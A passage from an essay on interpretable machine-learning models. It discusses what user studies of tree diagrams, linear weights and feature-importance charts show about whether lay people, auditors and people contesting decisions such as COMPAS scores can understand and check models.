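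Seeing the complete model can also be less helpful than seeing a well-chosen part of it. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood charts of feature importance and plots of the model's decisions better than a display of its architecture, even though only the architecture contained complete information about the model. Seeing the architecture first didn't consistently help them with the other explanations. The study also warns that people may read more into a clear explanation than it specifies.

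In most of these experiments, people saw a model only briefly. Bell's participants spent nine or ten minutes on the survey questions, and their answers affected no real student or homeowner. Their jobs made them more relevant than a random sample of the public, and many still misread the tree. But knowing about schools doesn't teach anyone to read a tree diagram, and a short training session might correct the mistake about the root. A teacher who used the same tree every term would also have many chances to learn from its errors.

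Auditors differ even more from these participants, because they can choose their own question and spend days on it. The best evidence about them is how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their test. They looked at the weights, saw that the value the model assigned to bathrooms didn't depend on the number of bedrooms, and invented an apartment that would expose the flaw. They write that this kind of analysis would have been more difficult with a black box. The weights therefore helped the researchers find the error, even though they seem to have distracted participants. This is only one example, and the researchers had built the model, but their analysis is much closer to an auditor's work than pricing a dozen apartments is.

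The experiments also didn't test whether people can use a model to contest a decision. Glenn Rodríguez lacked the COMPAS weights he needed to challenge his score. With them, he could have hired an expert to do the calculation. Poor results from lay people in short tasks are therefore weak evidence of how much access to a readable model would have helped him.

More recently, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) looked at the features themselves in *Improving Explanations*. They note that a loan applicant refused for low "character" learns little from that explanation without knowing what "character" means. They asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. For each dataset, a program selected the ten features that seemed most useful for prediction, then kept the five that people understood best. The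 resulting models remained accurate, but Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand the explanations better.

Additive models with curves also need testing, because they are the white boxes that come closest to boosted trees in accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh tested only linear formulas, and Bell tested only linear formulas and trees. A curve for late payments may be easier to grasp than a weight on the log-odds, but if eight weights were too many for people pricing an apartment, 30 curves could be worse. A lender considering such a model could test this by giving its loan officers past applications, including a few with known errors, and counting how many of the errors they catch with and without the curves.
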